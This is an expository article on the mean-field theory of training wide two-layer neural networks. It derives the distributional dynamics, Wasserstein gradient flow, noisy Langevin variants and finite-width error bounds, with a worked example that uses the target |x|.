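# Mean-field theory of training two-layer neural networks, and how rotational symmetry reduces its dimension

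## What is a two-layer network, and why describe it by a distribution of neurons?

Mean-field theory describes how a very wide neural network learns. The method comes from statistical physics, where a gas of interacting particles is easier to analyze if each particle responds to the density of all the others instead of to each one separately. Here the particles are the neurons (hidden units) of a network with one hidden layer, and the density is the distribution of their weights. In the limit of many neurons, this distribution evolves under gradient descent according to a deterministic equation. The equation has one variable for each parameter of a neuron, and there may be hundreds. If rotating the inputs leaves the learning problem unchanged, it reduces to an equation in one or a few variables.

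Two-layer networks are far simpler than the networks used in practice, but their mathematics is the furthest developed. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) describes global convergence for large networks as still poorly understood, but reports significant progress in the mean-field limit of the two-layer case.

### The network and its training

The network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one number. Each neuron computes a function φ(x; θ), where θ collects that neuron's own parameters. In the standard case

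φ(x; θ) = a σ(w·x + b).

Here w is the neuron's weight vector, w·x its inner product with the input, b an offset and a an output weight. The activation σ is a fixed non-linear function, for example the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(z, 0). A neuron then has D = d + 2 parameters. Some analyses fix a and b, and a neuron is then simply its vector w. The network's output is the average over its N neurons:

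f(x) = (1/N) [φ(x; θ₁) + … + φ(x; θ_N)].

The number N is the width. "Two-layer" refers to the two layers of weights, one into the hidden neurons and one out of them. Bach and Chizat (2021) point out in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* that no two terms of this average share a parameter. Everything below depends on this property, which would not hold with a second hidden layer.

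The data are pairs (x, y) from some fixed probability distribution, with y the number to predict. The population risk is the expected squared error,

R_N(θ₁, …, θ_N) = E[(y − f(x))²],

where E averages over the data distribution, as if data were unlimited. Nobody can compute this average from a finite sample. Stochastic gradient descent gets round the problem by taking one example at a time and moving every neuron a little:

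θᵢ ← θᵢ + 2η (y − f(x)) ∇φ(x; θᵢ).

Here η is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the neuron's parameters. The neurons influence one another only through the error y − f(x), which is the same for all of them.

On average this step equals −ηN times the gradient of R_N. The output carries a factor 1/N, so the gradient for any single neuron does too. Multiplying the learning rate by N cancels this factor and keeps each neuron's motion of order one however wide the network becomes (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*).

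The basic form of the theory also assumes that training uses each example only once. Each new example is then independent of the current weights, so the average step is a gradient descent step on the population risk. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) make this assumption and argue that it is nearly true in large-scale applications, where training visits each example at most a few times.

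### The risk depends only on the distribution

Multiplying out the square splits the risk into a constant, a term for each neuron and a term for each pair:

R_N = R₀ + (2/N) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ),

with

R₀ = E[y²], V(θ) = −E[y φ(x; θ)], U(θ, θ′) = E[φ(x; θ) φ(x; θ′)].

The constant R₀ is the risk of a network that always outputs zero. V is low for a neuron whose output correlates with the target. U is high for two neurons that respond alike, so it penalizes redundancy. In physics terms, each neuron is a particle, V is an external potential that pulls it towards useful positions, and U is an interaction that pushes similar particles apart.

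A case small enough to solve by hand makes this concrete. Let the input be a single standard Gaussian number x, let the target be y = |x|, and let each neuron compute max(wx, 0) with one adjustable weight w. Neurons with positive w respond only to positive inputs, and neurons with negative w only to negative ones. Then R₀ = 1 and V(w) = −|w|/2, while U(w, w′) is |ww′|/2 for two weights of the same sign and zero for opposite signs. Write A for the sum of the positive weights divided by N, and B for the sum of the sizes of the negative weights divided by N. The risk comes to

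R = ½(1 − A)² + ½(1 − B)².

Exchanging two neurons leaves A and B alone, and so leaves the risk alone. This holds in general, because the sums over V and U run over all neurons in no particular order. What matters is the neuron distribution ρ, which for a finite network puts mass 1/N on each θᵢ. Once the sums become integrals, the formulas make sense for any probability distribution, including a continuous one:

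f(x; ρ) = ∫ φ(x; θ) ρ(dθ),

R(ρ) = R₀ + 2 ∫ V(θ) ρ(dθ) + ∬ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ) ρ(dθ′).

All N! orderings of the same neurons give the same distribution ρ, and the description no longer involves N. The advantage that matters most for the reduction by symmetry is that a distribution can be unchanged by every rotation. In the plane, the uniform distribution on a circle centred at the origin has this property, but no finite set of weight vectors does unless they are all at the origin. Mei and colleagues note that only the description by ρ can therefore make full use of a rotational symmetry.

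Passing to general distributions costs little in accuracy. A finite network is a special case of ρ, so the lowest R_N cannot lie below the lowest R. In the other direction, draw N neurons independently from a best distribution ρ. The expected risk exceeds R(ρ) only because the double sum contains N terms in which a neuron meets itself, and the excess is

(1/N) [∫ U(θ, θ) ρ(dθ) − ∬ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ) ρ(dθ′)].

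Some draw must do at least as well as the average draw, so if K bounds the average of U(θ, θ), the two minima differ by at most K/N, the bound that Mei and colleagues state. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) connects this argument with Barron's 1993 approximation theorem, which also gives an error of order 1/N. The constant in Barron's theorem depends on the regularity of the target and not on the number of inputs. Both results concern which networks exist, and neither shows that training finds them.

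### Convex in the distribution, not in the weights

A function is convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. Descent on a convex function cannot get trapped in a poor local minimum.

The risk is not convex in the weights. In the example with N = 2, the weights (2, −2) reproduce |x| exactly, and so do (−2, 2), which are the same two neurons in the other order. Their midpoint, (0, 0), gives a network that outputs zero and has risk 1. More generally, R_N cannot be convex if N neurons can achieve a lower risk than one. If it were convex, averaging the best network's weights over all N! orderings would give N identical neurons, equivalent to a single neuron, with a risk no higher than before.

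In ρ the picture changes. Mixing two distributions in proportions 1 − λ and λ mixes their outputs in the same proportions, and for the squared loss this gives an exact identity:

R((1 − λ)ρ₀ + λρ₁) = (1 − λ)R(ρ₀) + λR(ρ₁) − λ(1 − λ) E[(f(x; ρ₀) − f(x; ρ₁))²].

The last term can only lower the risk, so R is convex. The barrier between (2, −2) and (−2, 2) disappears because both correspond to the same ρ.

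It does not follow that a wide enough network always trains to the optimum, and Blumenthal and colleagues identify this inference as a common source of confusion. Mixing distributions lowers the share of neurons in one place and raises it in another, without moving any neurons through the space between. Gradient descent cannot do this because it moves each neuron continuously through parameter space.

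Suppose the neurons form two separate clusters, half in a region S₁ and half in a region S₂, but the best distribution has 30% in S₁ and 70% in S₂. The convex path changes these shares without neurons crossing the gap between the regions. In training, a fifth of all neurons would have to cross it, and the gradient along the way may well push them back. As long as both clusters stay inside their regions, each keeps half the neurons, even if changing the shares would lower the risk. Mei and colleagues call this local conservation of mass.

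The hand-solved example shows the extreme case, in which one cluster is empty. Every neuron starts with a weight between 0 and 1. With small steps, training increases all the weights until their average A reaches 1. The network then matches |x| for positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones, with risk ½, and the weights stop changing. A distribution with half its neurons at 2 and half at −2 has risk zero. Mixing a fraction λ of it into the stuck distribution would give a risk of ½(1 − λ)², which falls as soon as λ rises above zero. But training can't lower the risk this way, because no neuron has a negative weight.

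If just 1% of the neurons start with negative weights, training succeeds because those weights grow until they average about −100. But it is slow, because the error on negative inputs shrinks at a rate proportional to the share of neurons with negative weights.

Failures of this kind also occur in high dimension. Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons on 320-dimensional inputs to separate two Gaussian distributions with the same centre but different spreads, using an activation that first falls and then rises. Two runs that differed only in the scale of the initial weights converged to different limits, one with low risk and one with high risk.

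Extra width does help training. Bach and Chizat generated data in the plane from a network of four ReLU neurons and trained wider networks to recover it. Five neurons are enough to represent that network, but training with five could fail to recover it. With 100 or 1,000, all the learned neurons converged to the original four. The theorems that turn this observation into a guarantee require conditions on the initialization, chiefly that the initial neurons cover every direction.

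### The factor 1/N and the kernel regime

The factor 1/N determines how the network learns. Let the output be α(N) times the sum over neurons. To change the output by a fixed amount, the N neurons must each move by roughly 1/(N α(N)). As the network widens, this distance stays constant if α(N) = 1/N, the mean-field scaling, but shrinks to zero as about 1/√N if α(N) = 1/√N. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, show that whenever N α(N) grows without limit, and the neurons start independently with outputs that average to zero, the network enters what they call lazy training, also known as the kernel regime. The weights barely move, the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights, and training amounts to regression with a fixed kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs). Such training is much easier to analyse,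 but the hidden neurons hardly adapt to the target. In their experiments, two-layer networks with 100 inputs generalised worse the lazier the training, and convolutional networks for images also lost accuracy. Mei and colleagues found in 2019 that, for a suitable scaling of the initial weights, a single training run begins with kernel behaviour and then shows mean-field behaviour for a longer period.

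### Where the description came from

The convex view is older than the mean-field theory. *Convex Neural Networks* (Bengio, Roux and colleagues, 2005) treated training as a convex problem in infinitely many variables, and solved it by inserting one hidden unit at a time, each found by fitting a linear classifier to a weighted sum of errors. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) analysed how well such networks generalise and showed that the hard step is finding the next unit to insert, which is a non-convex problem. For ReLU neurons, even approximating the solution within a constant factor is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

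In 2018 four groups studied what ordinary gradient descent does to ρ, rather than designing algorithms of this sort. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen gave explicit bounds on the gap between a network of N neurons and the limiting equation, which are useful once N is much larger than D. They also used symmetry to reduce the equation's dimension in worked examples. In *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) used tools from interacting particle systems to study both the limit and the fluctuations around it. They found fluctuations of order 1/√N during training which, under certain conditions, shrink to order 1/N by the end. They note that their derivations are formal asymptotic arguments, not full proofs.

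Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, used the limit mainly as a step toward a theorem about reaching the global minimum. Their setting is the most general in its choice of loss, since it allows smooth convex losses other than the squared error, but their result gives no rate.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved convergence to the limit without assuming in advance that the network's gradients are bounded, which Mei, Montanari and Nguyen had needed to do. They also proved that the neurons become independent as N grows. To see whether a limiting distribution appears in practice, they trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and plotted histograms of the trained output weights. The histograms for 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons were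 nearly identical.

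## What equation does the distribution of neurons follow during training?

Neurons influence one another only through the network's error, so a single equation for their distribution ρ can replace the N coupled equations for the individual neurons.

### From one training step to a moving distribution

A training step on the example (x, y) moves neuron i by 2η (y − f(x)) ∇φ(x; θᵢ). Averaging over the data, and writing f out as an average over neurons, gives

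2η E[(y − f(x)) ∇φ(x; θᵢ)] = −2η [∇V(θᵢ) + (1/N) Σⱼ ∇₁U(θᵢ, θⱼ)],

where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to the first argument. The bracket is the gradient, at θ = θᵢ, of the potential

Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′).

The first term is the pull of the target, and the second adds up the push from similar neurons across the whole network. Inserting the definitions of V and U combines them:

Ψ(θ; ρ) = −E[(y − f(x; ρ)) φ(x; θ)].

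So Ψ is low where a neuron's output correlates with the network's remaining error, and on average each training step moves each neuron downhill on Ψ.

Actual training uses single examples, not averages. Let time advance by 2η with each step, so that a short time Δt contains Δt/(2η) steps. Over that time the average parts of the steps add up to −Δt ∇Ψ, whatever the step size. The random parts are each of order η and largely cancel, leaving a total of order √(ηΔt), which vanishes as η shrinks. What remains is

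dθᵢ/dt = −∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ_t),

with ρ_t the neuron distribution at time t. A step size that varies during training only changes the speed of this clock.

To find the equation for ρ_t, take any smooth function h that is zero outside a bounded region, and follow its average over the neurons. By the chain rule, the average of h changes at the rate −(1/N) Σᵢ ∇h(θᵢ)·∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ_t). Both the average and its rate of change are integrals over ρ_t, so

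d/dt ∫ h(θ) ρ_t(dθ) = −∫ ∇h(θ)·∇Ψ(θ; ρ_t) ρ_t(dθ).

If ρ_t has a density, integration by parts moves the derivative from h to the density. Since h was arbitrary, the density must satisfy

∂ρ_t/∂t = ∇·(ρ_t ∇Ψ(θ; ρ_t)).

This is the mean-field equation, which Mei and colleagues call distributional dynamics. It is a continuity equation, like the one for a fluid whose mass is conserved. The product −ρ_t ∇Ψ is a current, density times velocity, and the divergence ∇· of a current measures the net flow out of a small region. The density at a point therefore rises exactly when more neurons arrive than leave. The equation is non-linear because Ψ depends on ρ_t. As the neurons move, the network's error changes, and so does Ψ.

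In the hand-solved example, with target |x| and neurons max(wx, 0), the potential is −(1 − A)w/2 for positive w and −(1 − B)|w|/2 for negative w, so all positive weights move at the same velocity, (1 − A)/2.

### A finite network solves the same equation

The derivation of the integral form does not require N to be large. Gradient flow is gradient descent in continuous time, here on the exact population risk. Chizat and Bach prove in general that when N neurons follow gradient flow, their distribution ρ_t, a sum of N point masses, solves the mean-field equation exactly. Point masses have no density, so for them the equation holds in its integral form.

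Under gradient flow, width therefore affects training only through the starting point. N neurons drawn at random from a smooth distribution ρ₀ only approximate it. The approximation improves as N grows, and Chizat and Bach show that the solution converges to the one that starts from ρ₀ itself. Stochastic gradient descent adds further error because it takes finite steps and uses random examples.

Point masses also never split, because two neurons that start with identical parameters receive the same gradient and stay identical. If every minimizer of the risk needs more than N distinct neurons, a network of N neurons cannot reach one. Mei and colleagues show that if V and U are smooth enough, a bounded initial density stays bounded at every finite time, although the bound grows exponentially. Neurons that start with a bounded density can therefore collapse onto a few points only in the limit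 of infinite time.

### Steepest descent when mass has to travel

The direction of steepest descent depends on how one measures distance. For the mean-field equation the right measure is the Wasserstein distance W₂, which comes from the theory of optimal transport. Think of ρ and ρ′ as two ways of piling up the same amount of sand. A transport plan γ specifies how much sand goes from each θ to each θ′, and

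W₂(ρ, ρ′)² = min over γ of ∫ |θ − θ′|² γ(dθ, dθ′).

For two networks of N neurons each, this means pairing each neuron in one with a neuron in the other to minimize the mean squared distance within pairs. Moving 1% of the neurons a distance of 10 gives the same mean squared distance as moving all of them a distance of 1.

With this distance, a short stretch of training of length τ solves approximately a minimization problem:

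ρ_{t+τ} ≈ the ρ that minimizes R(ρ) + (1/τ) W₂(ρ, ρ_t)².

The new distribution should have low risk, but every displacement adds a penalty, which grows as τ shrinks. To see that this reproduces the mean-field equation, suppose each neuron at θ moves by a small amount δ(θ). To first order, the risk changes by 2∫ ∇Ψ·δ dρ_t, and the penalty is (1/τ) ∫ |δ|² dρ_t. Their sum is smallest at δ = −τ∇Ψ, which is the motion that gradient descent produces. In this sense, training is a Wasserstein gradient flow of the risk. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* traces the small-step scheme to Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto, and notes that for a single particle it reduces to the implicit Euler method, a standard way to discretize ordinary gradient descent.

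The transport cost also explains why the convexity of R in ρ does not help training directly. Suppose a small share ε of the neurons could jump a distance L to a place where Ψ is lower by an amount c. The jump would reduce the risk by about 2εc and add εL²/τ to the transport cost. It lowers the sum of the two only if L² < 2cτ, so as τ goes to zero, every jump of fixed length is ruled out, however large the gain. Under a distance that compares densities point by point, a far jump would be penalized no more than a near one.

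Many different motions of the neurons can produce the same change in ρ. For example, rotating a rotationally symmetric cloud of neurons moves nearly all of them but leaves ρ unchanged. According to the survey, among all velocities that produce a given change in ρ, the one with the least kinetic energy is always a gradient. The velocity −∇Ψ is a gradient, so gradient flow produces its change in ρ with the least possible kinetic energy.

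### The risk never rises

Let h now be a short time, and compare the risk at times t and t + h. Expanding the quadratic formula for R gives the exact identity

R(ρ_{t+h}) − R(ρ_t) = 2∫ Ψ(θ; ρ_t) (ρ_{t+h} − ρ_t)(dθ) + E[(f(x; ρ_{t+h}) − f(x; ρ_t))²].

If the gradients involved are bounded, each neuron moves a distance of order h, so the output changes by an amount of order h and the last term is of order h². It drops out after dividing by h and letting h go to zero. The integral form of the mean-field equation, with Ψ as the test function, gives the rest:

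dR(ρ_t)/dt = −2∫ |∇Ψ(θ; ρ_t)|² ρ_t(dθ) ≤ 0.

The risk falls at a rate equal to twice the neurons' mean squared speed, so it stays constant only if no neuron moves. This holds for the continuous-time equation, but individual steps of stochastic gradient descent can still raise the risk if the sampled example is unrepresentative or the step is too large.

### Where training can stop, and where it should

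The formula for dR/dt identifies the fixed points at once. A distribution ρ is a fixed point of the mean-field equation if and only if

∇Ψ(θ; ρ) = 0 at every θ in the support of ρ,

where the support is, roughly, the set of places that contain neurons. Global minimizers satisfy a stronger condition: the support of ρ must lie entirely in the set where Ψ(·; ρ) takes its lowest value.

Both directions of the second claim follow from the identity for the change in risk, which holds for any two distributions. Suppose ρ satisfies the condition, and let ρ′ be any other distribution. Moving from ρ to ρ′ can't lower the average of Ψ(·; ρ), which is already at its minimum, and the squared term is never negative, so R(ρ′) ≥ R(ρ). Conversely, suppose some neurons are where Ψ exceeds its minimum by at least c > 0. Moving a small fraction ε of all neurons from there to the minimum changes the risk by at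 most −2εc plus a term of order ε². This total is negative for small ε, so ρ was not a minimizer.

A fixed point requires only that Ψ be flat where the neurons already are, so a neuron can sit on a hilltop, at a saddle or in a shallow valley. A minimizer also requires that Ψ be no lower anywhere else, including in regions no neuron has reached. In the hand-solved example, the start with only positive weights ends at A = 1 and B = 0. There Ψ is zero for all positive w, so no neuron moves, but for negative w it equals −|w|/2, which falls without limit. At the true optimum, A = B = 1, Ψ is zero everywhere.

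That last property holds for all neurons with a free output weight a. Their potential is proportional to a, which can take either sign, so Ψ has a minimum only if it is zero everywhere. A wide network of this kind is therefore at a global minimum exactly when no possible neuron would have an output correlated with the remaining error. At a fixed point, this may hold only for the neurons already in the network.

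The mean-field equation has many fixed points. The gradient of R_N with respect to θᵢ is (2/N)∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ), so every stationary point of every finite network is also a fixed point of the mean-field equation. If all neurons share one position θ*, the condition for a fixed point becomes ∇V(θ*) + ∇₁U(θ*, θ*) = 0, the same as for a network with a single neuron. Such a fixed point can be stable. Mei and colleagues prove that if Ψ curves upwards in every direction at θ*, any distribution that starts close enough to θ* contracts onto it exponentially fast, so the infinitely wide network converges to the function computed by a single neuron at θ*.

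Minimizers also tend to be concentrated. Mei and colleagues often observed this in numerical experiments and partly explain it. If V and U are analytic (given locally by convergent power series), then either Ψ is constant over the whole parameter space or the minimizer's support has zero volume. In the second case, if each neuron has only one parameter, the support is a set of isolated points.

### Adding noise

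Noise removes the gap between fixed points and minimizers, at the price of changing what training minimizes. Suppose that each step also shrinks the weights slightly and adds random noise:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + 2η (y − f(x)) ∇φ(x; θᵢ) − 2ηλθᵢ + √(4η/β) gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and λ sets the strength of the shrinkage (weight decay). β acts as an inverse temperature from physics, so a larger β means less noise. The shrinkage adds (λ/2)|θ|² to the potential, which becomes Ψ_λ.

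The effect of the noise follows from a Taylor expansion. Adding Gaussian noise of variance v to each coordinate leaves the first-order term of h unchanged on average, because the noise has mean zero. The second-order term contributes (v/2)Δh, where Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of second derivatives over the coordinates. With v = 4η/β and a time step of 2η, this amounts to Δh/β per unit of time. Integrating by parts twice transfers the Laplacian to the density:

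∂ρ_t/∂t = ∇·(ρ_t ∇Ψ_λ(θ; ρ_t)) + (1/β) Δρ_t.

Mei and colleagues print the noise term with √(2η/β), which would produce half this diffusion. The constant used here agrees with their limiting equation.

The new term is the diffusion term from the heat equation. It flattens peaks and fills in empty regions, so point masses spread out, and a network of N neurons follows this equation only in the limit of large N. The equation describes mean-field Langevin dynamics.

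Under this equation the risk can rise. If the neurons start at a minimizer of R, the noise pushes them off it. What falls instead is the free energy,

F(ρ) = ½R(ρ) + (λ/2) ∫ |θ|² ρ(dθ) + (1/β) ∫ ρ(θ) log ρ(θ) dθ.

The last integral is the negative of the entropy. It is large for concentrated distributions, so F trades accuracy against spread. To see why F falls, note that Δρ = ∇·(ρ ∇log ρ), which turns diffusion into a form of transport: neurons move down the slope of log ρ, from crowded regions to emptier ones. The whole equation is then a continuity equation with the potential Ψ_λ + (1/β) log ρ_t, and the argument used for the risk gives

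dF(ρ_t)/dt = −∫ |∇(Ψ_λ + (1/β) log ρ_t)|² ρ_t(θ) dθ ≤ 0.

At a fixed point, Ψ_λ + (1/β) log ρ must be constant, so the density satisfies

ρ*(θ) = (1/Z) exp(−β Ψ_λ(θ; ρ*)),

with Z a normalizing constant. This is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, except that the potential depends on the distribution it determines. Weight decay is needed here because, if Ψ is bounded, the exponential without it has an infinite integral, and the neurons would spread out for ever.

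The density ρ* is positive everywhere, so the fixed-point condition constrains the whole parameter space. Since F is convex, this makes ρ* its global minimizer. Mei and colleagues prove that there is at most one fixed point with finite free energy. These results do not determine whether or how fast the noisy equation reaches it.

In the hand-solved example, noise carries some neurons across w = 0 even when all the weights start positive. The minimizer of F is symmetric, with equal numbers of positive and negative weights. As β grows, the weights gather near two opposite values, and A and B both approach 1/(1 + 4λ). For λ = 0.01, that limit is about 0.96 and the risk is about 0.0015, compared with ½ for the distribution that was stuck. The remaining error comes from weight decay. A larger β also means less noise, so neurons take longer to cross.

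### ReLU neurons: direction and size

For ReLU neurons without an offset, the equation has a second form, with fewer variables. (An offset is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.) Because max(cz, 0) = c max(z, 0) for every positive c,

a max(w·x, 0) = a|w| max(u·x, 0), with u = w/|w|.

A neuron thus affects the output only through its direction u, a point on the unit sphere, and the product a|w|. Let ν⁺ be the distribution of mass on the sphere in which each neuron with positive a contributes |a||w|/N at its direction u, and define ν⁻ in the same way for negative a. These two carry all the information needed to compute the output:

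f(x) = ∫ max(u·x, 0) (ν⁺ − ν⁻)(du).

Their total masses can be any non-negative numbers and can change during training.

The motion separates in the same way. Write g(u) = E[(y − f(x)) max(u·x, 0)] for the correlation between the direction u and the current error. Then Ψ = −a|w| g(u), and its gradient gives

da/dt = |w| g(u), d|w|/dt = a g(u), du/dt = (a/|w|) ∇g(u),

where the last gradient is taken along the sphere. The first two equations imply that a² and |w|² change at the same rate, so neurons that start with |a| = |w| keep this balance. Under that condition a/|w| is +1 or −1, and the mass |a||w| = a² grows at the relative rate 2g(u) or −2g(u). Summing over neurons gives the pair of equations that Hajjar and Chizat (2023), in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, derive for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere:

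∂ν⁺/∂t = −∇·(ν⁺ ∇g) + 2g ν⁺,

∂ν⁻/∂t = ∇·(ν⁻ ∇g) − 2g ν⁻.

Neurons with positive output weights turn towards directions that correlate with the error, and gain mass wherever that correlation is positive. Neurons with negative output weights do the reverse. The equation for these dynamics is called a Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao gradient flow, which is steepest descent under a distance that accounts for both moving mass and creating or destroying it.

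The balance |a| = |w| also keeps neurons from reaching w = 0, where the gradient of a ReLU neuron's output jumps. Chizat and Bach point out that this jump in general prevents one from defining the gradient flow, even for finitely many neurons. They avoid the problem by replacing each weight with its signed square. With balanced weights, a neuron's mass changes at a bounded relative rate, so it cannot shrink to zero in finite time.

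When mass can grow, each cluster still keeps its number of neurons, but its share of the output can change quickly without any neuron crossing the gap. In the earlier example with target |x|, suppose 1% of the neurons are at w = −1. If all output weights are fixed at 1, then dB/dt = 0.005(1 − B), and B takes about 137 units of time to rise from 0.01 to ½. If the output weights also train, starting from 1, then dB/dt = B(1 − B), and the same rise takes about 4.6 units. However, growth is proportional to the mass already present, so if B starts at exactly zero, it stays there.

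## How closely does a finite network follow the equation over a fixed time?

A finite network departs from the mean-field limit because its initial weights are a random sample, its training steps have finite size, and each step uses a single example. For a fixed training time T, these errors vanish as the network widens and the steps shrink. The rate depends on N, T and the number of parameters D, and the dependence on T is much less favorable than the other two.

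One step covers a time ε = 2η, so training up to time T takes T/ε steps and uses the same number of examples.

### A twin for every neuron

The proof uses a coupling argument, which compares two random systems by building both from the same random draws. Draw N starting points independently from ρ₀. Give each neuron θᵢ a twin θ̄ᵢ that starts at the same point but moves as it would in an infinitely wide network:

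dθ̄ᵢ/dt = −∇Ψ(θ̄ᵢ; ρ_t),

where ρ_t solves the mean-field equation from ρ₀. Since ρ_t is deterministic, the twins do not influence one another. They start independent and stay independent, and at time t each has distribution exactly ρ_t. The real neurons do interact, because their potential depends on where all of them are. But if every neuron stays close to its twin, any small group of neurons is nearly independent. This is propagation of chaos, "chaos" being the old term for independence in the theory of gases.

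In 2019 Mei and colleagues compared the mean-field equation first with the twins, which are N independent draws from ρ_t, and then moved in stages to gradient flow, gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent. Moving one twin changes the risk by at most a constant divided by N, so with high probability the twins' risk stays within order 1/√N of R(ρ_t).

The next stage brings in feedback. Let Δ(t) be the largest distance up to time t between any neuron and its twin, with the neurons following gradient flow. Their velocities differ partly because they are at different points, and partly because all the other neurons have drifted from their twins too. If the gradients of V and U are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at most in proportion to the distance moved, these two effects contribute at most KΔ for some constant K. In addition, even the twins are only a finite sample of ρ_t, which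 shifts the velocity by some δ of order 1/√N, up to a logarithm. Altogether,

dΔ/dt ≤ KΔ + δ, with Δ(0) = 0.

Multiplying by exp(−Kt) turns this into a bound on the derivative of exp(−Kt)Δ, and integrating gives

Δ(T) ≤ (δ/K)(exp(KT) − 1).

This is Grönwall's inequality. An error of order 1/√N stays of order 1/√N, but the bound on it grows exponentially with time.

Finite steps add two more errors. The first arises because gradient descent holds the velocity fixed during each step, although it should change by order ε. This displaces a neuron by order ε² per step, or order εT over the whole run. The second error, from using single examples, is larger. One example's gradient has D components and a typical length of √D, so each step adds a random displacement of about ε√D. Successive displacements largely cancel, so after T/ε steps they add up to about √(DTε). Feedback can amplify both errors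 by a factor of exp(KT).

### An explicit bound

Mei and colleagues had already proved a bound of this form in 2018, as Theorem 3 of their paper. They assume that the activation φ and the labels y are bounded, and that the gradient of φ for a random input has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. They also assume that the gradients of V and U are bounded and Lipschitz, that the step size varies smoothly, that the neurons start as independent draws from ρ₀, and that training uses each example once. Then, with probability at least 1 − exp(−z²), the risk of the network differs from R(ρ_t) at every step up to time T by at most

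C exp(CT) · √max(1/N, ε) · [√(D + log(N/ε)) + z].

The constant C depends only on the bounds in the assumptions, not on N, D, ε or T. The same bound holds for the average over neurons of any function that is bounded by 1 and whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them, so it limits the error in the neuron distribution as well as in the risk.

For D = 100, N = 10,000 and ε = 0.0001, the square root of max(1/N, ε) is 0.01 and log(N/ε) is about 18.4. Without the prefactor C exp(CT), the bound at z = 0 is 0.01 × √118.4, or about 0.11, but its guaranteed probability is zero. Choosing z = 2 raises the bound to 0.13 and the probability to 98%. Halving the bound takes about four times as many neurons and a quarter of the step size.

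The prefactor is the real difficulty. The theorem gives no numerical value for C, but even C = 1 and T = 5 would multiply 0.13 by 148. And in high dimension T may have to grow. A neuron that starts in a random direction has an alignment of only about 1/√d with any particular direction. If alignment grows like exp(t), it takes a time of ½ log d to reach order one. Then

exp(CT) = exp(½C log d) = d^(C/2),

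which is a power of the dimension. To compensate, the width must be larger by a factor of d^C. For d = 100 and C = 3, that factor is a million. Mei and colleagues do not expect to improve the exponential in this generality, because the theorem also covers unstable dynamics. Better bounds for long training need more structure in the problem.

The hand-solved example with target |x| shows how instability magnifies a sampling error, although its ReLU neurons fall outside the theorem's assumptions. Suppose the output weights are trained, every neuron starts with |w| = a = 1, and each of 10,000 weights w is negative with probability 1%. The expected number of negative weights is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a typical draw might start at B = 0.011 instead of 0.010. Under dB/dt = B(1 − B), this gap of 0.001 grows to about 0.024 by the time the limiting network reaches B = ½. The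 gap then closes as both networks approach B = 1, but a Grönwall bound does not reflect this.

### Removing the dimension from the width

The 2018 bound is useful only if N is much larger than D. Mei and colleagues removed this requirement in 2019. For networks with fixed output weights, their new bound on the difference in risk is

K exp(KT) · { [√(log N) + z]/√N + [√(D + log N) + z]·√ε }.

The dimension D now appears only beside the step size. It can drop out of the first term because the N twins' combined push on a neuron differs from the push of ρ_t by an average of N independent random vectors, each with mean zero and bounded length. The cross terms in the expected squared length of this average vanish, leaving at most a constant divided by N, however many components the vectors have. Averaging over the data keeps the vectors' length bounded. The gradient from a single example has no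 such bound, so D stays in the second term.

With N = 10,000 and z = 0, the width part is about 0.03 before multiplying by the prefactor, whether D is 100 or 10,000. At D = 10,000 the 2018 formula gives about 1, which is too large to be informative about a risk of order one. The steps must still be much shorter than 1/D, so training needs many more than D examples. In one of the paper's applications, the network must separate two Gaussian distributions that have the same centre and differ in spread only within a subspace. For this task, the number of neurons the theorem requires falls from order d to a constant, but the number of examples stays of order d. The bound still grows exponentially with T, so even for fixed output weights it becomes useless once T reaches about (log N)/(2K).

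The 2019 theorem also covers trained output weights, for which φ = aσ is unbounded, provided that σ and the initial output weights are bounded. The condition on σ still excludes ReLU. The bound then contains a factor of exp(KT³) instead of exp(KT), because an output weight can grow in proportion to time. The interaction between two neurons contains the product of their output weights, so the feedback rate grows like T², and over a time T the exponent grows like T³. If training also adds noise, the bound becomes doubly exponential in time and again requires N to be much larger than D.

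### The kernel regime as a limit

The same equation contains the kernel regime as a limiting case. Multiply the network's output by a constant α, and let u_t(x) = y − f(x; ρ_t) be the remaining error, with y now a deterministic function of x. Each neuron's velocity gains a factor α, and so does the effect of its motion on the output, so the error changes α² times as fast. Measured on a clock that runs α² times as fast, the equations are

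∂u_t(x)/∂t = −E′[H(x, x′; ρ_t) u_t(x′)], dθ/dt = (1/α) E[u_t(x) ∇φ(x; θ)],

where E′ averages over a second input x′ and

H(x, x′; ρ) = ∫ ∇φ(x; θ)·∇φ(x′; θ) ρ(dθ).

H is a kernel that measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. It generally changes during training because the neurons move. But as α grows, the neurons move more slowly while the error keeps falling at the same rate. In the limit, H stays at its initial value, so the equation for u becomes linear and training becomes kernel regression.

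For fixed output weights and smooth enough interactions, Mei and colleagues bound the difference between the true error and the linear approximation by a constant times D^(3/2)t²/α. The constant depends on the initial risk, so the initial output must not grow with α. Independent output weights with mean zero ensure this. The bound also explains why, for any finite α, one training run can show both regimes, with the linear approximation good for short times and able to fail once the neurons have had time to move.

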